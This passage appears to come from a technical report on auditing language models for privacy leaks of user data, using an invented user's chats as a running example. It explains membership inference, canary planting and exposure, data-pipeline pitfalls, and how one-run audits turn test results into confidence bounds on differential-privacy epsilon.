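Rossi and colleagues tried this on four open models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. Using a cut-off of p = 0.01, they correctly detected the training data in all 31 comparisons and raised no false alarms in seven comparisons with data the models had not trained on. Seven is a small number, but the cut-off should keep false alarms to about one in a hundred if the generated strings match the real ones. Generating strings with the wrong mix of upper and lower case was enough to cause false alarms.

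The method gets much of its power from combining many weak signals. For the largest model, a loss-based attack distinguished individual real strings from generated ones with an AUC of only 0.586 across all the training data.

User conversations contain random codes, such as the order numbers and booking codes that people paste into support chats. To use these in a membership test, testers would need to know exactly how each kind is generated, including any check digits. A company that masks account numbers before training, as OpenAI's filter is meant to do, may have removed many of the codes the test needs. Even a successful test would mainly show how the model handles random codes, which may differ from how it handles a description of someone's illness.

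Some datasets without such codes can still be tested this way. Rossi and colleagues replaced the numbers in each of a set of maths problems and recalculated the answers, which gave them new problems with the same wording. After fine-tuning a model on 100 of the problems, they detected the training with a p-value of about 0.000002.

#### Calibration with neighbours

A tester who cannot train models without Marta's chat can instead compare the finished model's loss on her chat with its loss on similar texts, called neighbours. One neighbour might describe a 45-year-old tram driver who has just learned that he has epilepsy. Suppose the model's loss averages 2.3 across many neighbours, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and is 2.05 on Marta's chat. If the neighbours' losses follow a bell curve, fewer than 1% of them would be that low, which suggests that the model was trained on her chat.

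Choosing the neighbours is difficult. Neighbours that are too different from the chat do not show what loss to expect for it, but if they are too similar, the model's memorization of the chat lowers their losses too and hides the signal.

Rita, Zhang and Tramèr tested this idea on image classifiers in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), using an image generator to make variations of each picture. On a standard set of small photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best version of their method found 85% of the members. A version of LiRA with reference models found 97%, and an earlier method with neither reference models nor neighbours found 23%. For models trained with differential privacy, the three methods found 2.5%, 12.2% and 0.65% respectively.

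These results are impressive for a method that trains no extra models, but the test conditions were favourable. Rita and colleagues deliberately gave the test pictures wrong labels, which makes a model memorise them more strongly, and reported the best of several settings for generating the neighbours. Their best version also needs a copy of the model saved early in training, which a company's own auditors may have but an outsider usually will not. They left language models to future work.

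Earlier attempts to use neighbours with text have been less successful. In one approach, described in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small language model paraphrases the text by filling in masked words. The tester measures how much the probability changes between the original and the paraphrases, and compares this with the change in a reference model trained on the tested model's own output. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler neighbour attack on OLMo 2. Its average AUC was 0.59 overall and 0.55 on fine-tuning data, while the much simpler method of dividing the loss by how well the text compresses averaged 0.68 overall. This may be partly because swapping words often makes text less natural, which raises its loss whether or not the model trained on the original.

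### Testing whether a user was in the data

Marta's employer only needs to learn that at least one of her conversations the company used came from the epilepsy support service, not which one. A test of single conversations can miss this risk.

Suppose Marta had ten chats with the service, all about driving and epilepsy. To test one of them, the company trains reference models without that chat but may leave the other nine in. Those nine contain many of the same facts and phrases, so the reference models still predict the tested chat well. If their average loss on it is 2.05 instead of the earlier 2.3, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to about 0.9. The test then gives no evidence that the chat was in the training data, although the model may still reveal that Marta used the service.

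To test whether a user's chats were used in training, the company must therefore split the data by user, so that Marta's ten chats are either all in the training data or all held out. The data for the reference models must be split the same way. The testers then combine the evidence from each user's chats into one score.

Weak evidence from several chats can be strong when combined. If each of Marta's ten chats has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, their product is about 58. But multiplying the ratios assumes that the chats provide independent evidence, which is unlikely when one person wrote them all about the same problem. Testers should instead set a threshold from the combined scores of held-out users and compare Marta's combined score with it.

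If the model memorised only the chat with the hospital letter, multiplying the ratios adds noise from nine uninformative chats and may hide the signal. A test based on each user's highest-scoring chat would be more likely to detect it, so it makes sense to run both tests.

The number of chats per user can also affect how often users are wrongly flagged. Suppose the testers flag a user whenever any one of their chats passes a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the errors are independent, a held-out user with ten chats has about a 1% chance of a false flag, and one with a hundred chats has nearly a 10% chance. The testers should therefore compare users with similar numbers of chats and report the share of users wrongly flagged, not the share of chats. Measuring a per-user rate of 0.1% takes at least a thousand held-out users, and preferably many more.

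Rossi and colleagues' test for whole datasets also pools evidence, and a tester could treat one user's chats as the dataset. However, their main experiments used 100 identifiers, and few people paste that many random codes into their conversations. The method is better suited to checking whether a company used a whole customer-support archive than whether it used Marta's ten chats.

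## Planting canaries and measuring what comes out

A membership test can show that a company trained a model on Marta's chat, but not whether a stranger could get her phone number out of that model, so extraction needs its own test. Testers use canaries, which are made-up secrets planted in the training data, because trying to extract Marta's real number would expose her and give only one result. They can choose the secrets, decide how often the model sees each one, and test hundreds without involving a real person.

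### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the measure that many canary tests still use. The testers write a sentence with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They fill the gap at random and add the sentence to the training data. After training, they work out how probable the model finds the sentence with each possible number in the gap, and rank the numbers from most to least probable. Then

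exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit number has a billion candidates, and log₂(1,000,000,000) is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first therefore has an exposure of 29.9, the maximum. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of 19.9, and one in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1. Each extra point halves the number of candidates an attacker must try before reaching the secret.

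In the original experiment, the planted number was 281265017, and it ranked first in likelihood. The second-ranked number differed from it by one digit and was only about a fifteenth as likely under the model. The model was trained on five megabytes of financial news and was too small to store all of it.

Even so, typing "The random number is" would not have revealed the secret, because the model's most likely next digit was 0. An attacker would have had to know the first few digits or compare the probabilities of many candidates. Exposure can therefore detect memorization that ordinary use of the model would not reveal, so testers should separately report how many canaries they could extract.

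The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so 13.3 is a perfect score for a four-digit code but less than half the maximum for a nine-digit number. Testers rarely rank every candidate. If the canary ranks above 1,000 random alternatives, they know only that its exposure is at least about 10. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher values by fitting a curve to the scores of the sampled candidates and extrapolating.

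If a randomly chosen canary was not in the training data, every rank is equally likely. About half of such canaries have an exposure below 1, but a few rank very high by luck and raise the average to about 1.4. An average exposure of 1.4 is therefore no evidence of a leak.

Google used the method on Smart Compose, which was trained on the e-mails of millions of people to suggest how to finish a sentence. The testers planted phrases containing random words among about a billion training sequences, with each phrase appearing between one and 10,000 times. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. With 10,000 copies, exposure reached 10, which puts a canary in roughly the top thousandth of the candidates. At that exposure, a phrase with three random words, each from a list of 10,000, would still rank behind about a billion others.

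### Unusual or typical canaries

For years, developers who planted canaries in language models reported little memorization, while other researchers repeatedly extracted real training text from them. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute this discrepancy to the choice of canaries. The developers had planted random strings, which are not especially easy to memorize, while researchers who extract text find whatever leaks most easily.

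Panda and colleagues set out to build canaries that are. Each one starts with a piece of ordinary text and ends with a secret, which can be a single token. They tried several ways to choose the secret:

- **Rare token:** a token that hardly ever occurs in the training data.
- **Rare pair:** two tokens that are unlikely to follow each other or the text before them.
- **Model-based:** the continuation that the model itself considers least likely before training.
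- **New token:** a token added to the model's vocabulary that appears nowhere except in the canaries.

New tokens work well because a model stores a separate set of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes those numbers little unless the token appears. Even one canary can therefore change a new token's numbers noticeably, and the developer can delete or reset them afterwards.

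The team fine-tuned ten models and used a simple attack that flags every canary whose loss falls below a threshold. The main training data were conversations in which people describe themselves, and the models saw each canary about once. On one of the ten, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-0.5B, the attack found 49.6% of the new canaries that had been in the training data, compared with 4.2% of the older random canaries, at a false positive rate of 1%.

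The model was equally leaky in both cases, but a developer who used only random canaries would have concluded that it memorised very little. The 49.6% figure measures how much a single record can affect the model when testers make that record as conspicuous as they can. It is not Marta's risk, because no user can type a token that exists only in a test.

The difference between types of canary also appears in pre-training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) compared canaries that a model saw only once. A canary marked with random noise was easier to detect than a rare-token canary, while a loss-based test on ordinary text found nothing.

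#### High-temperature canaries

A company may want canaries that are easy to detect but still look something like its users' data. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, have a language model write such canaries at a high temperature. Raising the temperature setting makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, which produces stranger text.

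The Google researchers fine-tuned the company's Gemma 3 models on e-mails from the energy company Enron that became public during a federal investigation. To make the canaries, they asked a Gemma model to write realistic internal e-mails from an energy company around the year 2000. At a temperature of 0.8, it wrote a plausible note about a delayed propane delivery. At 2.0, an e-mail began with trading gossip and broke down into nonsense in several languages. At an infinite temperature, the model would produce random tokens.

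The prompt describes only the general kind of data, so nobody has to look at private records to write it, and staff can read the canaries freely. For example, a company that trains on chats might ask for a conversation in which a transport worker asks about a new diagnosis.

For each type of canary, Mitchell and colleagues planted 3,000 examples and held out another 3,000 for comparison. They ran a membership test on all of them. They also gave the model the first 50 tokens of each canary and checked how closely it reproduced the next ten.

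Canaries generated at high temperatures, which produce stranger text, worked best for membership inference. Those generated at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5 were easier to reconstruct, because a model is more likely to produce text that is already fairly close to its usual output. Canaries made of random tokens performed poorly in the membership test unless the model was trained on each one 30 times.

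The best temperature also depends on how much the model can learn during fine-tuning. To save compute, companies often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, whose size depends on a number called the rank. In tests on a one-billion-parameter model, temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best at rank 4, 1.5 at rank 16 and 2.0 at rank 64. When the researchers trained all the weights, the model memorised even random tokens so well that the membership test reached its maximum score.

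A poorly chosen canary can hide a leak. In one experiment, Mitchell and colleagues planted each canary once and added far too little noise during training for a meaningful differential privacy guarantee. They treated a result as worrying if it was at least as strong as finding 75% of members at a false positive rate of 25%. Only the canaries written by the language model met that threshold. An auditor using any of the older types would have had no warning that the noise was inadequate.

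#### What looks unusual to a model

People can also misjudge which canaries will be unusual to a model. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, planted network addresses and computer names in records like those that security teams keep. Half were realistic and half came from ranges reserved for use in manuals, which should have made them stand out. Yet three of the four models memorised the realistic ones more strongly, probably because addresses from the manuals had already appeared many times in the pre-training data. In one of these models, the average exposure was 4.88 for the realistic canaries and 3.85 for the others, out of a possible 6.66.

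Planting several types of canary therefore makes sense. Conspicuous canaries help estimate the worst case, while realistic ones, such as a chat from the invented tram driver that includes a phone number, better indicate the risk to users like Marta.

### How many canaries, how often and where

#### The number of canaries

A small set of canaries can miss a common leak. If testers plant 20 and extract none, the true extraction rate for canaries of that kind could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. If they plant 1,000 and extract none, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. Testers also need a similar number of unplanted canaries, drawn from the same source, to measure false positives.

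Large sets of canaries take up training data and can harm the model's performance. Mitchell and colleagues' 3,000 canaries, at ten copies each, made up 6.4% of the training data, and including many copies of the more unusual ones made the model slightly worse at predicting real e-mails. Panda and colleagues' one-token secrets made up less than 0.003% of the tokens in their training data.

According to *Detectability without Interference* (2026), canaries in the same training run can interfere with one another and lower the estimate of leakage, and choosing canaries that interfere less raises the estimate.

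The effect can also go the other way. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on customers' questions to a bank, with canaries added in the form of invented customers who each had a four-digit code. When every canary appeared four times, the median exposure was 3.36. When other canaries appeared more often in the same run, the median for those with four copies rose to 13.29, the maximum possible for a four-digit code. An auditor could have judged the same four copies nearly harmless or fully exposed, depending on the other canaries in the test. Training a second model with a different mix of canaries would reveal the problem.

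#### The number of copies

A user may give the same phone number in several chats, so testers should plant some secrets more than once. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers between one and 50 times each. They then gave each model the text that came before a secret and checked whether the secret appeared in its answer.

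Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B revealed at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times in their training data. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 copies, and VaultGemma 1B never did. No single number of copies is safe for every model, so a company has to test its own. Noor and colleagues also trained each model with differential privacy, at ε = 5, and extracted no secrets even at 50 copies, though a better attack might still succeed.

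#### The position in training

It also matters when the model sees the canaries, and the direction of the effect depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers often lower it towards the end of training. Schwarzschild and colleagues planted eight copies of each canary in different parts of the bank data and measured the median exposure, again out of 13.29:

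| Position of the eight copies | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

When the learning rate is constant, canaries added late in training are the most exposed, as late records were in Hayes and colleagues' membership tests. If the rate falls during training, the last updates are too small for the model to learn much. Testers who added all their canaries at the end of such a run would get a score no better than chance, even though the model clearly memorises canaries added earlier.

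The spacing between copies also matters. In a model that reads screenshots, two copies of a canary left a stronger trace when 125 updates separated them than when 16 did. The simplest precaution is to scatter the copies at random throughout the run and record where each one appears.

### How masking changes what a model memorises

Schwarzschild and colleagues' main finding is about the text around a secret. When a company fine-tunes an assistant, each example usually pairs an input, such as a user's message, with the reply the model should give. The model reads both, but the loss covers only the reply, so training directly rewards predicting the reply and not the input.

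In the bank experiment, the customer's code was always in the reply. One version of the data also had the code in the customer's message, while the other replaced it there with the word "redacted". After training, the researchers hid the code from the message in both cases and measured how well the model had memorized it.

The median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after 64 copies when the code was visible during training, but reached the maximum by 16 copies when the code was masked. For the model that read screenshots, the median was only 1.39 after 128 copies with the code visible, but reached the maximum after four copies with it masked.

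This happens because a model can predict a visible code by copying it from the message, without memorising which customer it belongs to. If the code isn't in the message, the model can predict the reply only by memorising the code. To confirm this, the researchers put a different code in the message after training. The model trained on visible codes gave the new code every time in the bank test.

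They also disguised the codes, for example by turning the digits into a scrambled sequence of fruit names. The message still contained all the information, but the model had to decode it. Exposure was generally between the other two results, so memorization seems to depend on how hard the secret is to work out from the input, not only on whether it is there.

Careless masking could therefore make a leak worse. Suppose Marta asks the assistant to draft an e-mail to her employer, and both her message and the draft contain her phone number. If the privacy filter removes the number from her message but leaves it in the draft, the company has recreated the masked condition from the experiment. If the filter removes both copies, the model has no phone number to memorise, so testers should check that the filter treats both sides of a conversation alike.

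The results for visible codes don't justify leaving secrets in the data. They come from short artificial codes in fine-tuning and are weak evidence about pre-training, where the loss usually covers the whole text. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low exposure in this setting as a privacy guarantee.

The choice of context also affects how to interpret other canary tests. In Noor and colleagues' data, the input stopped just before the e-mail address or phone number, and the model had to supply it. Models may need more than ten copies to memorise an address that the user has already typed in the same message. A good audit plants some secrets that appear earlier in the same message and some that don't, and tests each with the secret visible, hidden and swapped for another. If the model completes a secret only when it is visible, the model is copying it from the input, which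 is not a leak.

### How a canary test can miss a leak

#### The canary never reaches the model

Companies clean their data before training, and the cleaning can remove canaries. Suppose testers plant 500 invented phone numbers, each in ten identical chats, and count what is left after every stage:

| Stage | Canary chats left | Chats with the number intact |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | 5,000 | 5,000 |
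| Removing duplicate chats | 500 | 500 |
| Masking names and numbers | 500 | 30 |
| Choosing half of the chats for training | 250 | 15 |

If the testers then extract nothing, they may report that the model leaked none of 500 secrets repeated ten times each, when it saw only 15 of them, once each.

As a control, testers should make this count at every stage, up to the exact examples that enter training. Searching for the number alone can miss chats in which a filter has reformatted or replaced it, so each canary chat should also carry an identifier outside its text so testers can track it. At the last stage, they should check that the software has not cut off the end of a long chat and that the loss covers the part containing the secret. They also need this count for canaries meant to test synthetic text or cluster summaries, where a minimum cluster size may discard them as well.

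Some canaries are especially likely to be filtered out. Rossi and colleagues note that web crawlers can learn to skip random strings that have no context. By contrast, more than 23,000 natural identifiers, such as hashes and shortened links, remained in the public training collection Dolma after its makers filtered out personal details and removed duplicates in several rounds. A filter that rejects low-quality text might likewise remove a high-temperature canary but keep a real chat.

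Duplicate removal creates a subtler problem because it deletes identical copies of a canary but would probably keep Marta's ten chats, which are all worded differently. Testers can imitate her chats by putting the same invented phone number in ten differently worded conversations.

A canary that the filter removes is some evidence that the filter works. But a filter that catches a neatly written phone number may miss one that a user spells out in words, and OpenAI's filter has no category for illness. Testers should therefore plant one set of canaries before the filter, to test the whole system, and another after it, to see what the model would do with a secret that got through.

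Kapelinski and Kreutz planted canaries, ran software that replaces each identifier with a code, and then tested whether four models had memorised the original identifiers or the codes. Average exposure for the codes was between 0.88 and 1.63, close to chance. Average exposure for the originals fell by 40% to 61%, but was still above 2 in two of the models.

That remainder is puzzling, because the software should have removed the originals before training. A copy may have survived in a free-text field, or the models may have assigned those values a high probability from the start. Training a model with no canaries and measuring the same exposures would help distinguish these two explanations.

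#### The canary is too hard to memorise

A canary can pass through every stage and still represent a real secret poorly. It may be too random for a small LoRA to learn, too similar to text the model saw in pre-training, or easy to copy from the input.

Testers can check whether a canary test works by including some canaries that the model should memorise, such as ones repeated far more often than any real user's details would be. If the test doesn't detect even those, it is probably broken. In the Smart Compose test, the rise in exposure with 10,000 copies showed that the method could detect memorisation in that model.

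Testers can also plant real text that is safe to use, such as chats employees wrote for the purpose, and run the same membership test on that text and the canaries. If the chats are easier to detect than the canaries, the canaries are too weak. Mitchell and colleagues compared their canaries with genuine Enron e-mails they had kept out of the training data, and the high-temperature canaries were easier to detect. Testers should compare the highest scores as well as the averages.

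#### The test run differs from the real one

To keep canaries out of its product, a company may train a separate model for the audit. Small differences in training between that model and the product's can then change the audit result. When Kapelinski and Kreutz reduced the number of weight updates from about 2,400 to 300 and changed nothing else, average exposure fell by about two points. Panda and colleagues found that increasing the learning rate for one model from 0.00002 to 0.00005 raised the share of new-token canaries they could detect from 28.2% to 54.6%.

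An audit of a training run with fewer updates or a lower learning rate could miss leakage in the final model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting the canaries in the run that produces the final model, which also avoids the cost of a second run. If the company does train a separate model for the audit, it should use the same data pipeline, learning rate and number of updates.

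## Turning guesses into a leakage estimate with a confidence level

A membership test on canaries produces two counts, the number of planted canaries the attack flagged and the number of held-out canaries it flagged by mistake. Testers can convert these into an audited lower bound, the smallest ε consistent with how well the attack did. If this bound is higher than the ε a company claims for its training method, the claim is probably wrong. Such errors do occur. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions flawed proofs, problems with computer arithmetic and careless handling of random seeds.

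### From two rates to a value of ε

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any set of outputs. Take the set of all trained models that would lead the attack to flag a particular canary. If the canary was in the data, training produces such a model with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR). If it was not, the probability is the false positive rate (FPR). The definition then gives

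TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

Panda and colleagues detected 49.6% of new-token canaries at a false positive rate of 1%. With 500 planted canaries and 500 held-out ones, those rates would give 248 true positives and 5 false positives. If δ is small enough to ignore, the raw leakage estimate is ln(0.496 / 0.01), or about 3.9.

The same limit applies to the canaries that the attack does not flag, so ε is also at least ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR)). Here that gives only 0.7, and testers use the larger of the two bounds. The second formula is useful for an attack that mainly recognises non-members.

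The raw estimate depends heavily on those 5 false positives. With 4, it would have been 4.1. Testers can account for chance with the Clopper-Pearson method, which finds the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced each count. The true positive rate could be as low as 45.1% and the false positive rate as high as 2.3%, with a 2.5% chance of error on each. The 95% lower bound is therefore ln(0.451 / 0.023), or about 3.0.

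The 95% describes the method, not this particular result. If the true ε is 2.5 and testers repeat the whole audit many times, they will report a bound above 2.5 in at most one audit out of twenty. The 95% holds only if they choose the threshold before seeing the results. If they try fifty thresholds and report the highest bound, its confidence level is below 95%.

A more serious problem with this calculation is that Clopper-Pearson assumes independent trials, but all 1,000 canaries were tested on the same model, and one canary can affect how well the model memorises another. The traditional solution is to train hundreds or thousands of models, some with a given canary and some without, and count each model as one trial. Few companies could afford to do this for a large language model.

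### Testing many canaries in one training run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that a single run can be enough. Their audit works as follows:

1. Flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether to plant it.
2. Train the model once.
3. Give each canary a score, such as its loss, that indicates whether the model trained on it.
4. Guess "planted" for the canaries with the strongest signs of membership and "held out" for those with the weakest. Make no guess about the rest.
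5. Count the right guesses.

Suppose first that δ is zero. Before training, the odds that a given canary is in the data are even. Under differential privacy, the finished model can be at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it, so seeing the model can raise the odds to at most e^ε to 1. The chance that a guess is right is therefore at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

Each guess has at most this chance of being right even if the auditor already knows the coin flips for all the other canaries, so the limit holds however the canaries affect one another. The number of right guesses is therefore no more likely to reach a given total than a binomial count, which is the number of heads in the same number of flips of a coin that lands heads with this chance.

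Suppose an auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 95 right. The raw estimate of ε is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. For the lower bound, the auditor finds the largest ε at which the chance of 95 or more right guesses is at most 5%. That ε is about 2.2, which corresponds to a success probability of 89.8%.

The method also gives a valid bound for the earlier example, provided that coin flips decided which canaries to plant. The attack flagged 253 canaries and was right about 248 of them. Counting only the flagged canaries as guesses and ignoring the others gives a lower bound of about 3.1. This is close to the earlier 3.0 but doesn't assume independence.

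The coin flips are essential for the same reason a membership test needs a random split between members and non-members. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes an audit that does not need random assignment, which would help when nobody planted canaries before training.

If the auditor flips a separate coin for each chat, the bound on ε applies to single chats. A bound for users requires one coin for all of an invented user's chats.

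### What a perfect score can prove

The number of guesses puts a ceiling on the result. If all r guesses are right, the largest ε that the test can establish is the one at which a perfect score has a 5% chance:

(e^ε / (1 + e^ε))^r = 0.05

| Guesses, all right | Highest possible 95% lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |

These figures ignore δ. With δ = 0.00001, *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) puts the ceiling at 6.45 for 2,000 canaries and 7.83 for 10,000. It also puts a ceiling of 5.6 on the traditional method for 1,000 trials.

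Ten right guesses out of ten do not prove a serious leak, because a system with an ε of only 1.05 would produce that score one time in twenty. The number of guesses limits how large an ε a test can refute, even if the model leaks every canary. This limit matters most when a company claims a large ε. At 95% confidence, an auditor needs at least 165 right guesses without a mistake to refute a claim of ε = 4, and about 8,900 to refute a claim of ε = 8.

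#### When a test finds no leaks

The same arithmetic applies to a test that finds no leaks. If each output independently has a probability p of revealing something private, the chance of seeing no leaks in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If testers read 300 published summaries and find no leaks, up to 1% of such summaries could still be leaking. A company that publishes 10,000 of them could then have up to 100 leaks. Showing that the leak rate is below one in a million would take about three million summaries with no leaks.

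These limits assume that the testers recognise every leak they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limits also assume that the outputs are independent, but 300 summaries written from the same batch of chats may amount to far fewer than 300 separate tests.

The same rule limits how large an ε the audit can show. Even if all 100 guesses are right, the true error rate could be about 3%, so the ceiling is ln(0.97 / 0.03), or about 3.5.

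### Why one-run audits find too little

A valid lower bound can still be far below the true ε. Steinke and colleagues tested their method on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. At each update, DP-SGD caps the influence of every record and adds Gaussian noise. They planted canaries directly in the updates and observed every intermediate version of the model. For theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they found lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. They also tried several numbers of guesses and reported the highest bound, which, as they acknowledge, reduces the confidence below 95%. Choosing the number of guesses on one set of canaries and testing on another would avoid this.

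A shortage of guesses cannot explain the whole gap. At ε = 4, at most 98.2% of guesses can be right on average. In an idealised case with that accuracy, 10,000 guesses give a lower bound on ε of 3.87.

#### Gaussian noise

Noise partly explains why an audit's estimate can fall well below the stated ε. Steinke and colleagues analyzed a simple system that publishes one number per canary, with Gaussian noise added. The exact guarantee is ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible attack finds only 9.2% of the members, which gives an estimate of ln(9.2/1), or about 2.2. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it finds 1.8%, which gives ln(1.8/0.1), or about 2.9. An auditor will hardly ever see an output that reveals as much as the stated ε allows.

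An auditor can get a better bound by keeping only the most confident guesses, which are more accurate, but with too few guesses it is harder to rule out luck. With 100,000 canaries, the best bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

The δ lowers the bound further. With 100,000 canaries and δ = 0.00001, the guarantee allows about one complete leak per run on average. Within that guarantee, a system might have no such leaks in 19 runs out of 20 and about 20 in the other run. A bound with 95% confidence has to allow for that run. Steinke and colleagues doubt that real training behaves like this, but found no general way to rule it out.

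#### What a single run cannot show

In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) derive exactly how well the best possible guesser can do. They illustrate the limits of one-run audits with three procedures that could easily pass one but are not differentially private at any finite ε.

One procedure publishes a single record, chosen at random. This completely exposes one person, but an auditor guessing about many canaries learns about only one of them. Another procedure publishes the whole dataset with some small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 1%, even the best auditor guesses correctly only 50.5% of the time on average, because 99% of runs reveal nothing.

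The remaining procedure takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knew every entry except Marta's could work hers out from that output, but an auditor who has to guess all the entries at once does no better than chance. Differential privacy protects against an attacker who knows everyone else's data, and the auditor in a one-run test usually lacks that knowledge. Keinan and colleagues call this problem interference and consider it the main obstacle to auditing DP-SGD in one run.

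Letting the auditor skip canaries largely solves the problem of a leak that exposes only some of them, as long as the leak exposes enough canaries for a meaningful number of guesses. Skipping does not help with rare outputs or interference.

### Tighter audits

The simplest way to improve the estimate is to use a better attack. A stronger membership test raised the lower bounds on leakage for image classifiers by up to three times in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025).

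Testers can also add more canaries, since each extra one adds little work to a single run. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) raises the question of whether they can keep doing so to get ever higher confidence. Keinan and colleagues found that adding canaries helped only up to a certain number, after which interference outweighed the benefit. They audited DP-SGD at ε = 2 on a model with 1,000 weights, using canaries that each affected a single weight. The average bound was 0.49 with one canary per weight and 0.62 with eight.

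Telling the guesser the right answer after each guess reduces the interference between canaries. If several canaries affect the same weight, the guesser can then subtract the effect of those it already knows about. The bound provably remains valid, and in a simplified version of DP-SGD it kept rising as more canaries were added.

#### Using the whole error curve

The bounds so far describe privacy with one pair of numbers, ε and δ. An alternative, f-differential privacy, uses a curve that gives the lowest false negative rate (the share of members missed) any attack can achieve at each false positive rate. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, test whether the auditor's guesses are more accurate than a proposed curve allows.

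With Gaussian noise, a single number, μ, determines the whole curve relating an attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate. An attack that finds 9.2% of members at a false positive rate of 1% implies μ = 1, which corresponds to ε = 4.38 at δ = 0.00001. The auditor can therefore estimate the full ε without waiting for a very rare output. This estimate depends on the assumed curve, so it may be wrong if a programming error changes the shape of the noise.

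Mitchell and colleagues report leakage as μ instead of ε, even for models trained without differential privacy. They calculate it as

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For 49.6% and 1%, μ is about 2.3. They use the threshold that gives the highest μ, leaving out the extremes where luck dominates, and estimate a 95% interval by repeatedly resampling the scores. This gives an estimate of leakage rather than a guaranteed lower bound. It also has a ceiling: with 3,000 planted canaries and 3,000 held out, a perfect attack scores 7.17.

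According to Xiang and colleagues, the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues still underestimates the leakage for Gaussian noise. Their own method comes much closer because it accounts for how the auditor selects guesses. The most confident guess out of a million should almost certainly be right, but earlier methods treat it like any other guess.

However, the theorem behind this method is too strong as stated. Under it, no system can give an auditor a better chance of a high score than one that meets the same privacy limit and leaks each record independently. For example, a system might publish all its data with probability 10% and otherwise publish nothing. An auditor guessing ten coin flips would then get all of them right at least 10% of the time. If each record leaked independently with probability 10%, a perfect score would occur only about 0.25% of the time. The method can therefore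 overstate ε when records tend to leak together, so it is safer to treat its results as estimates than as guaranteed bounds.

#### Canaries that do not affect one another

Liu and Xiong designed the UniAud audit to make canaries less dependent on one another. In its image version, each canary pairs random numbers with a random label, so learning one canary does not help the model predict another. The auditor compares the model's loss on the label used in training with its loss on a fresh random label, so a canary that is hard to predict does not distort the result.

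With 2,000 canaries, UniAud gave a lower bound on ε of 3.06 for a small network whose theoretical ε was 8. The best result with mislabelled photographs was 1.22. This version of UniAud trains the network only on canaries, so the audit can show whether the training software adds enough noise, but not how much a finished chat model leaks about its users. Another version, UniAud++, mixes the canaries with real data and keeps the model useful.

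One of Liu and Xiong's results looks odd because the lower bound, 1.09, exceeds the network's theoretical ε of 1. This could be chance, since they report dozens of results, but it could also come from the test's design. The test involves guessing which of two labels the network trained on, which amounts to replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so it can leak up to twice as much as either. If the theoretical ε refers to adding or removing a record, as it usually does for DP-SGD, the two numbers are not directly comparable.

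### An audited ε of 1 and a theoretical ε of 4

Panda and colleagues used the one-run method on language models they had fine-tuned with DP-SGD at a theoretical ε of 4. They created 1,000 canaries, planted half of them and made 100 guesses, using only the probabilities the finished model assigned to text. Across four experiments with GPT-2, new-token canaries gave an average lower bound on ε of 0.97 at 95% confidence, while random canaries gave 0.09. The bound reached almost 1.3 on two larger versions of GPT-2.

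The true ε for this training could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 4. Several things contribute to the gap, and the audit cannot show how much each one matters.

Some of it is statistical. A lower bound of 1 on the leakage requires about 81 correct guesses out of 100, which give a raw estimate of about 1.45. Even if every guess had been correct, the lower bound at 99% confidence would have been only 2.99.

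The auditor also had much less information than the theory assumes. The theoretical ε has to hold against someone who sees every update during training, whereas Panda and colleagues looked only at the final model. Steinke and colleagues' audits of image classifiers show a similar difference. At a theoretical ε of 4, they found 1.8 with access to every update and about 1.3 with only the final model.

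The details of the canaries and the training mattered as well. Panda and colleagues varied them one at a time, always with a theoretical ε of 4:

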